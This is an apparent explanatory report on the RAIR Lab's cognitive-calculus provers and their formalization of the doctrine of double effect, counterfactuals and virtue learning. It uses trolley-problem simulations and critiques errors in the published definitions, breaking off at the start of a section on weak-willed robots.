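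- Talos is an earlier prover for DCEC\*, written in Python on top of SPASS, another first-order prover. RAIR Lab's *TALOS* describes it as fast on most proofs but "bare bones" in its proof output. People can run it themselves or, with a key from the lab, over the web. Its code repository, RAIR Lab's *Talos*, has no releases.
- EminenceProver handles DCEC\* and an inductive relative, IDCEC. Its documentation, *Eminence Prover*, describes a prover for higher-order modal logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, and it sends work to several existing provers instead of one. The documentation is undated.
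- Spectra, which supplied the plans in the meeting-room test, is a planner and not a prover. According to RAIR Lab's *Spectra*, it accepts DCEC formulas as descriptions of states and actions, and it uses ShadowProver to reason about them.

Spectra gives the best evidence of recent upkeep. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about open-source software, listed the last change to Spectra's code as 3 February 2025 and showed that Spectra depends on version 1.40 of the lab's prover. The 2024 paper *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* used ShadowProver for its deductive calculus and a new program, ShadowAdjudicator, for uncertain reasoning. ShadowProver was thus still in use in the mid-2020s, but that doesn't show that anyone is actively developing it.

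Talos looks dormant. The RAIR Lab (2023) listed it among the current projects in its website menu, along with ShadowProver and HyperSlate, but that is weak evidence that anybody maintains the code. The lab did not list EminenceProver there. EminenceProver's design would end the dependence on a single first-order prover, which is an advantage, but there is no published evaluation to compare it with ShadowProver.

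The lab's installation instructions also conflict, so at least one set must be out of date. The lab asks users to run ShadowProver on Java 8, released in 2014, and warns that it does not work on newer versions. But the instructions for Spectra, which requires Java 17, tell users to install that version before building ShadowProver. For first-order reasoning, ShadowProver uses the lab's modified copy of SNARK from August 2012, according to RAIR Lab's *snark*. Govindarajulu and colleagues planned in 2019 to connect ShadowProver to other first-order provers. This would be easy, because the algorithm only needs the first-order prover to answer first-order questions, and any prover that accepts equality could replace SNARK.

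## How is the doctrine of double effect turned into a test a machine can run?

ShadowProver can test an action against a moral principle only after someone has written the principle as formulas. In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did this for the doctrine of double effect, which concerns actions that do both good and harm. Its central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, is that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it will also slow the patient's breathing, but may not stop the patient's breathing in order to end the pain.

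According to *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, historians usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it because it is central to many legal systems and because experiments suggest that ordinary people's judgments follow it. It also suits DCEC, since two agents can do the same thing with the same results but with different intentions.

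### The clauses in words

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord start with an informal version. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- C1: The action is not forbidden.
- C2: Its net good is greater than some positive amount γ.
- C3a: Good effects are all that the agent intends.
- C3b: The agent intends none of the harm.
- C4: The good does not come about by means of the harm.
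- C5: If the action does harm, the agent wishes that things were different and that the action were unnecessary.

C1 comes from ethical theories based on duty, and C2 from theories based on consequences. C3a makes C3b redundant, but the formal version includes both because its C3a is weaker. The formal version leaves out C5, which requires reasoning about situations that do not occur. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) later returned to C5.

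### The clauses in formulas

Let Γ be everything in the model, including the physics of the scene and the agent's mental states, and let σ describe the situation. Agent a performs an action of type α at moment t. The horizon H is the last moment at which effects count.

A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that someone supplies this function. The action starts the fluents in a set α_I and ends those in a set α_T. The formal conditions are:

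- **F1**: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). There is no proof that the agent ought to refrain from the action.
- **F2**: Γ ⊢ Σ (y from t+1 to H) [Σ (f in α_I) μ(f, y) − Σ (f in α_T) μ(f, y)] > γ. For every later moment up to the horizon, add the utilities of what the action starts and subtract the utilities of what it ends. The total must be greater than γ.
- **F3a**: For some moment y after t and up to H, Γ ⊢ I(a, t, holds(f, y)) for some good fluent f that the action starts, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬holds(f, y)) for some bad fluent f that it ends. The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 must still hold if we ignore all the other good effects.
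- **F3b**: For every such moment y, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, holds(f, y)) for every bad fluent f that the action starts, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬holds(f, y)) for every good fluent f that it ends. There is no proof that the agent intends any harm.
- **F4**: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(f, t1), holds(g, t2)) for every bad fluent f and good fluent g that hold at moments t1 and t2 after the action and up to H. The operator ▷ means "is a means to". Three similar conditions cover harms and benefits that consist in a fluent's *not* holding, such as a person's not being dead.

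F1 appears here in its intended form. The preprint has an extra negation sign before O, which reverses the test, so that F1 holds when there is no proof that the action is allowed. An action that a consistent Γ explicitly forbids would then pass, and one that Γ explicitly allows would fail. The trolley examples would not reveal the mistake, because an action that the model neither forbids nor permits passes both versions.

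F1 and F3b also hold only when a proof does *not* exist, which no program can always establish.

### Deleting the victim

The event calculus describes what starts and ends each condition, but not which effects an agent uses to bring about others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore define ▷ with a thought experiment: remove the things involved in the harm, and see whether the good still comes about. If it does, the harm was a side effect. Otherwise, it was a means. A program can carry this out in three steps:

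1. List the names in the description of the harm. For hungry(jack) the list contains only jack. For married(jack, sister(mary)) it contains jack, mary and sister(mary).
2. Delete from Γ every formula that contains a name on the list.
3. Try to prove from the remaining formulas that the good does not come about. If there is a proof, the harm was a means to the good.

The good must also come later than the harm.

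Step 2 of the printed definition contains a mistake. The thought experiment requires the formulas in Γ that contain none of the names in θ, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write as ⊗(Γ, θ). But the definition uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which keeps only the formulas that contain at least one of those names. The same subtraction appears in their published conference version.

Suppose somebody pushes P3 in front of a trolley to save P1. The literal definition would keep the formulas about P3 and delete the fact that P1 is on the track. Nothing would then imply that P1 dies, so the push would pass F4. In the published simulation the push fails, so the program evidently uses the intended version.

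The definition also uses "if … then" where it should use "and". Read literally, it counts a condition that never holds as a means to every later condition. This causes no problem in F4, which covers only effects that occur.

Step 2 assumes that each object has only one name. Suppose P3 is the foreman, and Γ places "the foreman" on the track. Deleting the formulas that mention P3 would leave the foreman on the track. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer a second definition that also deletes formulas that mention names provably equal to those on the list. Neither definition removes a person whom Γ mentions without a name, as in "somebody is standing at position 3".

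### Switch and push

The simulations use two trolley problems, a type of ethical dilemma that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A trolley runs along track 1 towards two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5, who cannot get out of the way. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, but P3 is standing further along that track, at position 3. In the push case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3.

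The trolley moves one position per moment. Each dead person has a utility of −1, every other fluent has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

**F1.** The only duty in the published model is to save P1 and P2. Nothing forbids throwing the switch or pushing P3, so both actions pass. If the modeller adds a prohibition on pushing people in front of trolleys, the push fails F1, and F4 is not needed to rule it out.

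Read literally, F2 rules out both actions. Throwing the switch directly changes only the trolley's track, a change with a utility of 0. If we include later consequences, P3's death makes the total negative. Saving P1 and P2 adds nothing, because they were never dead, so the action does not end their deaths.

The sum therefore needs a baseline, which is what happens if the agent does nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the action and use the simulations to compute F2. Relative to this baseline, diverting the trolley "ends" the deaths of P1 and P2 and "starts" the death of P3.

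The horizon here is 10, and each death counts from the moment of collision. If the agent does nothing, P1 is dead for 7 moments and P2 for 6, which gives −13. If the agent throws the switch, P3 is dead from moment 6, which gives −5 and a net utility of 8. If the agent pushes P3, P3 is dead from moment 3, which gives −8 and a net utility of 5. Both net utilities are well above 0.5.

Adding up moments has an odd result. If there were only one person on each track, diverting the trolley would kill P3 at moment 6 instead of P1 at moment 4, for a net utility of 2. F2 would therefore allow the agent to save one person by killing another whose death comes two moments later. Counting each death once would give a net utility of 0, and F2 would not allow the diversion.

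A longer horizon doesn't always make F2 stronger, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say it makes the doctrine stronger. In the switch case, nobody has died yet with a horizon of 3, so the net utility is 0 and the action fails F2. With a horizon of 10, it passes.

**F3a.** By R14, the agent's duty leads it to intend that neither P1 nor P2 ever die. F3a requires an intention about a single fluent at a single moment, such as P1's not being dead at moment 10. That narrower statement follows logically from what the agent intends, but no schema in the 2017 list allows the inference that an agent intends what follows from its intentions. ShadowProver verified F3a for both cases, so it presumably used a premise or rule missing from the paper.

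Such a rule must be narrow. If it also used facts about the scene, an agent that intends to save P1 and P2 by the only available method would also intend P3's death, and the switch would fail F3b.

The corrected version of R13, under which intentions succeed, causes more trouble here. It would let us prove that P1 and P2 survive because the agent intends them to, even if nobody touches the switch.

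**F3b.** Nothing in the model says that the agent intends P3's death, so both actions pass.

**F4.** The harm in both cases is dead(P3), so we delete every formula that mentions P3. In the switch case, this removes P3 from track 2. The agent still diverts the trolley, and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect and the action passes. In the push case, the deletion removes both P3 and the push. The trolley continues along track 1 and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death is a means and the push fails.

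The simulations agree with the usual verdicts, and only F4 distinguishes the two cases. This table gives the published sizes and times.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, so the total was about 4.2 seconds. The push probably takes less time at F4 because one harmful means is enough to fail the test, whereas an action passes only after the program has checked every pair of harm and benefit. These times would suit an engineer checking a policy in advance, but they are long for braking decisions in a car. The two cases are about the same size, so they don't show how the time grows with the number of formulas.

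### When the harm and the good share an object

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and find it less intuitive when somebody breaks a window by hitting it with a bat. The description of the blow mentions both the bat and the window, so the test deletes both. The result is correct, but for the wrong reason, since a window that isn't there can't break. The same thing happens in their less troublesome example, throwing a stone at a window, because its description also mentions the window.

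In that example the test reaches the correct verdict for a poor reason, but in medicine it can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a nurse gives patient p morphine, which relieves the pain and slows the breathing. The harm is slowedBreathing(p) and the good is relieved(p). The test deletes every formula that mentions p, which removes the patient and the injection. The bat example works only on the assumption that a condition does not hold unless something has started it. On that assumption relieved(p) no longer holds, so the test counts the slowed breathing as a means to the relief and rejects the morphine.

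The same happens with any treatment whose benefit and side effect affect the same patient, a central kind of case for the doctrine in medicine. The verdict also depends on how the modeller describes the good. If the good is the end of inPain(p), deletion leaves nobody in pain, so the good still comes about and the morphine passes.

Names can cause similar errors. Suppose Mary throws the switch and the modeller calls the victim on track 2 sister(mary). The list of names then includes mary, so the test deletes Mary's action along with her sister. The trolley runs on and kills P1 and P2, so the switch fails F4.

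The test can also be too permissive when the victim is the source of the danger. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. In one simulation, the AI leaves a gun unlocked because the doctrine permits killing an attacker to save four law-enforcement officers. ShadowProver took 3 seconds for this on a laptop.

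Under the 2017 test, deleting the attacker also deletes the threat, so the officers survive and the attacker's death counts as a side effect. Many people would accept this verdict as self-defence. But the same reasoning applies to an innocent patient with a deadly infection. Deleting the patient removes the infection, so killing the patient to protect five others passes F4. Only a separate prohibition under F1 could rule out the killing.

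F1 is hard to rely on for this in the 2021 model, where preventing people from achieving their goals is forbidden unless the doctrine overrides the prohibition. But under C1, an action can satisfy the doctrine only if it isn't forbidden. Whether the shooting is forbidden therefore depends on whether it satisfies the doctrine, and vice versa. The short paper doesn't explain how to resolve this circularity.

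One advantage of deleting the whole person is that it helps with the "problem of closeness", which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists among the criticisms of the doctrine. Somebody who pushes P3 might say, "I only intended his body to stop the trolley; I didn't intend him to die." F3b can't rule out this defense, because it checks only the intentions that Γ attributes to the agent. F4 can, because without P3 there is no body to stop the trolley.

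### The looping track

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues as evidence that people use the doctrine. Many participants judged trolley problems, and their choices followed the doctrine regardless of their backgrounds, their ethical views, or the order of the problems. The study used 19 problems and described four in detail. The simulations cover the first two of these.

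In the third type of case, the side track loops back to the main track, so a diverted trolley would come round and kill the people on the main track from the other side. But P3 is standing on the loop, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. The rescue therefore works only because the trolley hits P3. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that empirical studies find people judge this diversion permissible, and that most philosophers agree, although the doctrine of double effect rules it out. This counts against their claim that people's choices follow the doctrine.

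The evidence also concerns human agents. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged robots and humans differently in such dilemmas. If that is generally true, a robot that follows the standards people apply to one another may not behave in a way they accept from a robot.

Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with the loop case. The agent diverts the trolley to get it away from the people it is about to hit. This creates a new danger, that the trolley will come round the loop, and hitting P3 removes that danger. The agent diverts the trolley *because* it will hit P3, since diverting it would otherwise be pointless, but not *in order to* hit him. Somebody who pushes P3 onto the track does so in order for the trolley to hit him. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord summarize triple effect as allowing harm as a means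 as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it.

They claim that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through C4, but C4 forbids harm as a means, which triple effect sometimes allows. The formal test shows this conflict in the loop case. If we delete P3 from the loop, the trolley comes round and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means and the diversion fails F4.

The claim is true in a weaker sense. If triple effect consists of F1 to F3b, every action that passes the full test also passes triple effect, because the full test only adds F4. On this reading, double effect is the stricter doctrine. Yet the abstract lists triple effect among "increasingly stronger versions of the principle", and a later survey, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), also calls it the stronger version.

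Dropping F4 does not produce triple effect either, because the push fails only F4 and would then be allowed, while Kamm's distinction is meant to forbid it. To separate the push from the loop, the model would have to derive that the person who pushes P3 intends the collision, while the person who diverts the trolley onto the loop does not. DCEC has no rule that derives an agent's intended means from its goal and its choice of action. A modeller can add the intention by hand, but the test result would then only reflect the modeller's judgment.

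### Other ways to formalize the doctrine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their computational simulations of the doctrine are the first, but in their own review of earlier work they credit two groups with implementations.

An early program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, described in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, looks ahead at the consequences of each possible choice, uses constraints to rule out some choices, and then ranks the rest by preference. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia object in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015) that the program's rules label the killing as intentional in the push case and unintentional in the switch case, so the programmer has already made the moral judgment. Each new case also needs a new program. F3b is open to a milder version of this objection, since the agent has a harmful intention only if the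 modeller's premises lead to one.

Berreby and colleagues model the world without ethics and apply the doctrine as a separate layer. They use an event calculus in answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions consistent with a list of rules. Their conditions resemble C1 to C4, except that the good only has to be at least as great as the harm. They decide what counts as a means by tracing causes instead of deleting objects. The death on the side track is not a means, because it plays no part in the chain of events that saves the others. Tracing causes should also give the right answer for morphine, because slowed breathing is not one of the causes of the pain relief. They hold that the push violates two conditions, because a death that serves as a means is also intended. In the 2017 model, the push violates only F4.

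In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya later used counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if some event had been different, to test for both double and triple effect. Their method follows Judea Pearl's theory of causation. To check whether a harm was a means, they ask whether the good would still have come about without it. For example, the morphine would still have relieved the pain if the patient's breathing had stayed normal. This test avoids the trouble with shared objects because it changes the harm and leaves the victim in place. Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, also use counterfactuals in their logic-programming models of the switch, push and loop cases.

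Martin Bentzen's 2016 version of the doctrine is model-based. Its formal semantics covers actions, causes, intentions and utilities. It draws on Pearl and on John Horty, whose logic of agency Bringsjord and colleagues had used for their hospital example. Bentzen applied it to a dilemma for robots that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it an important first step but note that no program implemented it.

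They make a different objection to the two groups that have programs, whose logics are extensional and so can run into contradictions like the one in the knife example. The objection is sound for a robot that has to reason about what other people know and intend. The trolley simulations do not test this advantage of an intensional logic, since they involve only one agent's own intentions. The logic programs reach the same verdicts without modal operators.

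The richer language would be more useful when one agent judges another's action, for example when a robot has to work out whether a nurse knows that a doctor's order complies with the doctrine. But the 2017 version cannot express this, because the test that combines conditions F1 to F4 is defined outside DCEC, though each condition is stated in it. The test's definition refers to what can be proved, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that adding such a notion to the calculus needs care. They leave to future work the formulas that would let agents know, or know that others know, whether an action passes.

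## What was added for self-sacrifice, counterfactuals and virtue?

The 2017 version of double effect prohibits some acts that most people admire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, an agent may not use the death of any human being as a means, including the agent's own. A bystander who jumps in front of a runaway trolley to save others therefore acts impermissibly. Members of the RAIR Lab extended the calculus to handle such cases, counterfactuals, and virtue.

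### Dying to save others

In a variant of the push case, there is nobody to push. The trolley is heading for P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. An agent, a, can jump onto the track at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills a. The net utility is 5, the same as for pushing P3. Nothing forbids the jump, and a intends to save P1 and P2 but not to die.

Only F4 fails. Deleting every formula that mentions a removes the jump, so a's death counts as a means.

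The deletion test is even stricter toward the agent than the doctrine as stated in words. Suppose an agent a diverts the trolley onto an empty track and sprains a wrist on the lever. The formula for the harm now contains a, so the test deletes the throwing of the switch and counts the sprain as a means to the rescue.

Govindarajulu and colleagues revise three clauses of the informal doctrine:

- C1: The agent believes that the action is not forbidden.
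- C2: The agent believes that the net good is greater than γ.
- C4: The agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that the bad effects fall only on itself.

The clauses on intention (C3a and C3b) and on the agent's reluctance (C5) stay the same.

With the exemption, the jumper passes. Somebody who pushes P3 still fails C4, even if P3 asked to be pushed. A jumper who wants to die still fails C3b, because the exemption changes only C4.

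Dying to save one other person still violates C2. If only P1 is on the track, a's death has a disutility of 8 and P1's would have had a disutility of 7, so the net utility is −1. A parent who dies to save one child therefore violates C2, unless the modeller gives the child's life more weight.

Conditions C1 and C2 were about the facts in the 2017 version, but are now about the agent's beliefs. If the two figures on the track are mannequins, the jump saves nobody and so fails the old C2, but it passes the new C2 because the agent a believes that it saves two people. This seems a fair way to judge a person, but it is a weaker check on a robot, since a robot with mistaken utilities can pass.

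C4 is stricter because it requires knowledge, and in DCEC an agent can know only what is true. If the sudden stop injures a passenger whom the agent *a* hadn't noticed, *a* didn't know that the harm would fall only on itself, and the exemption doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the utility function counts the grief of *a*'s family as a bad effect. A robot's destruction is mostly a loss to its owner and to the people who rely on it, so if it counts as a harm at all, it rarely falls on the robot alone. The exemption is therefore more useful to a robot that judges or predicts what people do than to one that decides whether to sacrifice itself.

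The phrase "only on itself" requires de se belief, a belief that an agent has about itself as itself. Suppose a hospital is on fire, and a robot at a control panel can close a door that will save a ward and destroy the robot in corridor B. The robot at the panel is in corridor B but doesn't realize it. It knows this:

K(r, t, confined(harm, robotIn(corridorB)))

where confined(h, x) means that harm h falls only on x. As far as the robot can tell, it is about to destroy a colleague, so the exemption should not apply. What the exemption requires is

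K(r, t, confined(harm, r\*))

with the star of DCEC\*. The plain name r would not be enough, for the same reason as in the example of unit 7 and the roster. Govindarajulu and colleagues use C4 to show that a logic for ethics needs such beliefs. But they leave them out of the small calculus for which they present their proof algorithm, so that calculus cannot express the exemption.

The full revision needed no new operators, because DCEC\* already had the star. The RAIR Lab lists a 2017 conference paper with the formal model and a 2019 book chapter. The researchers also implemented the model, tested it in software simulations and released the code. They left out C5, which standard treatments of the doctrine usually omit. They were also planning 3D versions of simple trolley problems in the framework used for the meeting-room test.

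### If I had not been there

C5 requires statements about situations that do not exist, such as "If I had not been there, I would not have thrown the switch." The material conditional, the "if" of classical logic, cannot express these because φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. The speaker was there, so "I was not there" is false, and the conditional is true whatever follows, even "I would have thrown the switch twice." Bringsjord and Giancola give the example that Officer Smith would have thrived if the robot had been more empathetic. As a material conditional, this is automatically true because the robot was not more empathetic.

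In their 2017 paper on counterfactuals, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a new connective, ↪, to DCEC. To test φ ↪ ψ, one gives up enough premises to make room for φ and checks whether ψ follows from the rest:

The counterfactual φ ↪ ψ ("if φ were true, ψ would be true") is derivable from a set of formulas Γ if and only if φ contradicts itself, or some subset Γ′ of Γ is consistent with φ and Γ′ + φ ⊢ ψ.

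A second rule derives ψ from φ and φ ↪ ψ. Two more rules allow the same inference within an agent's beliefs, knowledge or desires, so an agent can believe a counterfactual.

One of their examples has two premises, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To suppose that Socrates is not mortal, we can drop the second premise and keep the first. It follows that he is not human, so "if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human" is provable.

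But we can also drop the first premise and keep the second, which makes "if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human" provable too. The definition requires only that *some* consistent subset lead to the conclusion, and it sets no order for giving up premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that φ ↪ ψ and φ ↪ χ together give φ ↪ (ψ ∧ χ). This inference fails here, because no consistent subset proves that Socrates both is and is not human. A rule that kept general laws in preference to particular facts would settle this example.

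For the same reason, adding new information can never make a provable counterfactual unprovable. Suppose the premises imply that John would be well if he had gone to the doctor, and we then learn that the doctor was away that day. The old premises are a subset of the new ones, so the counterfactual remains provable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove this property, monotonicity, as a theorem, but it is a drawback in a logic for counterfactuals.

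R_B causes another problem. By R_B, an agent that believes it was there also believes the material conditional "if I was not there, the trolley flew away". If a prover adds this derived belief to the premises, the conditional alone can serve as Γ′, and the agent then believes that the trolley would have flown away in its absence. The test is sensible only if Γ contains the beliefs the modeller wrote down and not their consequences. ShadowProver's loop adds consequences as it runs, so a program has to keep the original beliefs separate from the derived ones.

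Counterfactuals with "or" are also difficult. From "if John had gone to the doctor or taken his medicine, he would be well", we would like to infer that each step alone would have been enough. Without further assumptions, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can prove only that at least one of them would have been. They prove the stronger conclusion by assuming that each step is consistent with the premises, but when the supposition contradicts known facts, the premises rule out both steps.

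The program that implements the rules uses ShadowProver. In the worst case it searches every subset of the premises, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. It must also confirm that each candidate subset is consistent with φ, which no program can always do in first-order logic. It therefore searches for a contradiction up to a time limit and assumes consistency if it finds none, so it can wrongly accept a counterfactual.

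The program was tested on 16 problems with 2 to 15 premises each. Each test used a φ that the premises refute and three conditionals: a sensible counterfactual, a material conditional from φ to a contradiction, and a counterfactual from φ to a contradiction. The material conditional is provable, but the counterfactual from φ to a contradiction should not be.

| Conditional | Mean time | Shortest | Longest |
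|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible counterfactual | 2.496 s | 0.449 s | 11.14 s |
| Absurd material conditional | 0.169 s | 0.089 s | 0.341 s |
| Absurd counterfactual | 19.7 s | 1.93 s | 120.67 s |

The long times in the last row are mainly timeouts. The test shows that the program can handle small problems and reject blatant nonsense. It doesn't show whether the program also proves opposite conclusions, as the published definition implies it would for Socrates. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord plan a larger set of problems that people have judged.

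### The missing clause

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then use the connective for C5, which they split into two conditions. Under C5a, the agent desires that its situation be different. Under C5b, it believes that in a different situation it would not perform the action. They cite a 2014 study by Migliore and colleagues, in which people took longer to give such counterfactual answers when the situation had moral content. They take the delay as a sign of substantial counterfactual reasoning, although people might also hesitate because the situations are upsetting.

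The event calculus has no objects that stand for situations. The two researchers add a sort for them, a fluent in(a, σ), which means that agent a is in situation σ, and a relation that specifies which actions are available in which situation. In C5a, the agent believes that it is in σ and wants to be in a different situation with at least one harmless action, meaning one that is not forbidden, starts nothing bad and ends nothing good. C5b is

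B(I, t, β ↪ ¬happens(action(I, α), t + 1))

where I is the agent itself, β describes the better situation, and α is the action that the doctrine allows in the actual one.

Their program derived C5a in about 0.78 seconds and C5b in about 8.4 seconds on the dilemmas from the double-effect study. Clause F5, which was missing from the 2017 test, has therefore been implemented. They call their version of C5a "a mere first formulation", and it has three weaknesses.

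- The wish in C5a has to come from the premises, because no schema in the published list yields a desire. The modeller decides in advance whether the agent is reluctant.
- C5b is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an agent believes it would throw the switch in any situation whatever. The model also contains the common knowledge that agents without a dilemma choose harmless actions. A subset with only that second belief is enough to prove C5b.
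- C5 is meant to ensure that the action is unavoidable, but neither half checks this. If the trolley has an emergency brake that the agent ignores, the agent can still wish for a better situation and pass.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also prove that if an agent has a duty that depends on φ and believes that it has this duty, then it would have acted had it believed φ. A robot that missed an alarm could use this theorem to explain why it did not act. They derive the theorem from R4 and R14, but those rules establish only that the agent would have intended to act. Deriving the act itself also requires R13, under which every intention succeeds.

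### Learning from people one admires

Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it, where virtues are stable character traits such as honesty. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) note that little of the theory had been stated precisely enough for a machine. They suggest that people might find a robot with stable traits easier to understand and predict, but don't claim that virtue ethics is better than other theories. Their formalization, which they call "embryonic", covers only the learning of virtue from exemplars.

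The formal account of virtue is based on the work of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. On her account, we understand "honest" much as we understand "water", by pointing at examples rather than by knowing a definition. We find moral exemplars by noticing whom we admire, then study them to learn their traits. The formal version has four steps.

**Admiration.** The definition comes from the OCC model, a psychological theory of emotions by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins:

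holds(admires(a, b, α), t) ↔ Θ(a, t′) ∧ B(a, t, a ≠ b ∧ t′ < t ∧ happens(action(b, α), t′) ∧ ν(action(b, α), t) > 0)

Agent a admires b's action α if a is pleased, written Θ, and believes that someone else, b, did α earlier and that α's total utility ν is positive. Θ is not defined further, so the modeller can choose how easily an agent is pleased, if at all.

The function ν is the sum from F2 and needs the same correction for what would happen without the action. Without the correction, it gives the jumper's rescue a utility of −8 instead of 5. The earlier *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* also requires an admired action to start nothing bad, so nobody could admire the jumper even with the correction.

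A learner l treats e as an exemplar if l has admired e at n or more moments. The formula counts moments, not deeds, so admiring a single deed for long enough could meet the threshold.

A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ of a kind of situation and a kind of action. The virtue extension adds an operator, Trait, and a schema for it. When an agent performs actions of one kind in several situations, the schema allows the inference that the agent has the trait that generalizes them. One way to generalize is anti-unification, which replaces the parts that differ with a variable. For example, it generalizes hungry(jack) and hungry(jill) to hungry(x).

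The earlier paper required the agent to do α in a large fraction of the relevant situations. The later definition requires only a minimum number of cases, so someone who tells the truth five times and lies five hundred times can have both the trait of truthfulness and the trait of lying.

If a learner l believes that an exemplar has a trait ⟨σ, α⟩, then l acquires the trait and from then on does α whenever σ holds. This rule isn't limited to the traits that made l admire the exemplar, so a robot that admires a surgeon for saving lives would also learn the surgeon's habit of shouting at nurses.

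A person is n-virtuous if at least n agents treat that person as an exemplar, and a trait is an n-virtue if at least n virtuous agents have it. The printed formula for an n-virtue omits the requirement that these agents be virtuous, so, read literally, it counts any trait shared by at least n agents as an n-virtue.

### The honest seller

The example is a marketplace. Seller a has two items, one new and one old, and answers truthfully when asked about them. Another agent, d, watches and learns this trait:

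⟨B(d, t, holds(x, t) ∧ ν(utter(x), t) > 0), utter(x)⟩

In words, when d believes that an item is in state x and that saying so has positive total utility, d says so. When somebody then asks d about a third item, d answers correctly. The researchers extended ShadowProver with the new schema and definitions, and it produced the answer in 3.6 seconds. The earlier paper has a similar example with broken and unbroken goods, but only as a specification. The trait learned in that example is to state whatever holds, so an agent that followed it literally would go on stating facts indefinitely.

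The run tests only part of the theory. The program was given as input that d regards a as an exemplar, so it did not have to infer this from admiration. The example also has no dishonest seller and no admired person with a bad habit, cases that would show whether the method identifies virtues or merely copies behaviour.

The learned honesty is also conditional, since d speaks only if it believes that the truth does more good than harm. This is close to consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. Govindarajulu and colleagues had set aside Thomas Hurka's earlier formal account, in which virtue is love of good things or hatred of bad ones, partly because nobody had shown that it differed from consequentialism. Their own account is open to the same objection, because both admiration and the learned trait depend on utilities. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*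 leaves open where those utilities come from and lists uncertainty, more complex traits and realistic cases as further work.

Other researchers have since taken a different approach. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) say that few such agents exist because virtue is hard to formalize and the dilemmas needed to train them are hard to resolve. They propose training agents in role-playing games with reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour through rewards. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) presents what its author, Stenseke, believes is the first implementation of moral agents based solely on virtue ethics. The marketplace program is earlier, but it covers only one trait, and its definition of admiration depends on a utility function that the modeller must supply.

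## Can a robot be weak-willed, and how would the logic show it?

An agent that follows DCEC's rules does whatever it recognizes as its duty, but people often don't. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) describes a man called Jones who knows he ought not to drink himself unconscious and earnestly wants not to. But when he is with his hard-drinking friends, he has one highball after another until he collapses. This weakness of will is called akrasia, from the Greek, and someone who shows it is akratic.

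In the passage of Plato's *Protagoras* that Holton (2009) quotes in *Akrasia*, Socrates denies that weakness of will occurs, holding that nobody freely chooses what he believes to be bad over what he believes to be good. Aristotle accepted that people do this and tried to explain it. As Thero (2024) reads him in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, desire cuts off the reasoning that would have led to the right act, and a rival line of reasoning leads to the tempting act instead.

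Augustine recalled helping to steal pears from a neighbour's tree as a youth and delighting in the wickedness of the theft. Thero, a co-author of the robot paper, uses "Greek akrasia" for cases in which the belief about what is right gives way at the moment of action, and "Augustinian akrasia" for cases in which the belief remains but the will fails. The robot paper sets out to model the Augustinian kind.

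Bringsjord and colleagues hold that real akrasia requires felt experience, which only persons have, and that robots cannot be persons. But they think a robot could have a purely "intellectual" version, a term they take from the philosopher John Pollock, in which its beliefs, desires and acts form the same pattern without any feeling. Readers who reject the argument about persons can still use the model, since the formulas don't represent feelings.

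### Robert's grudge

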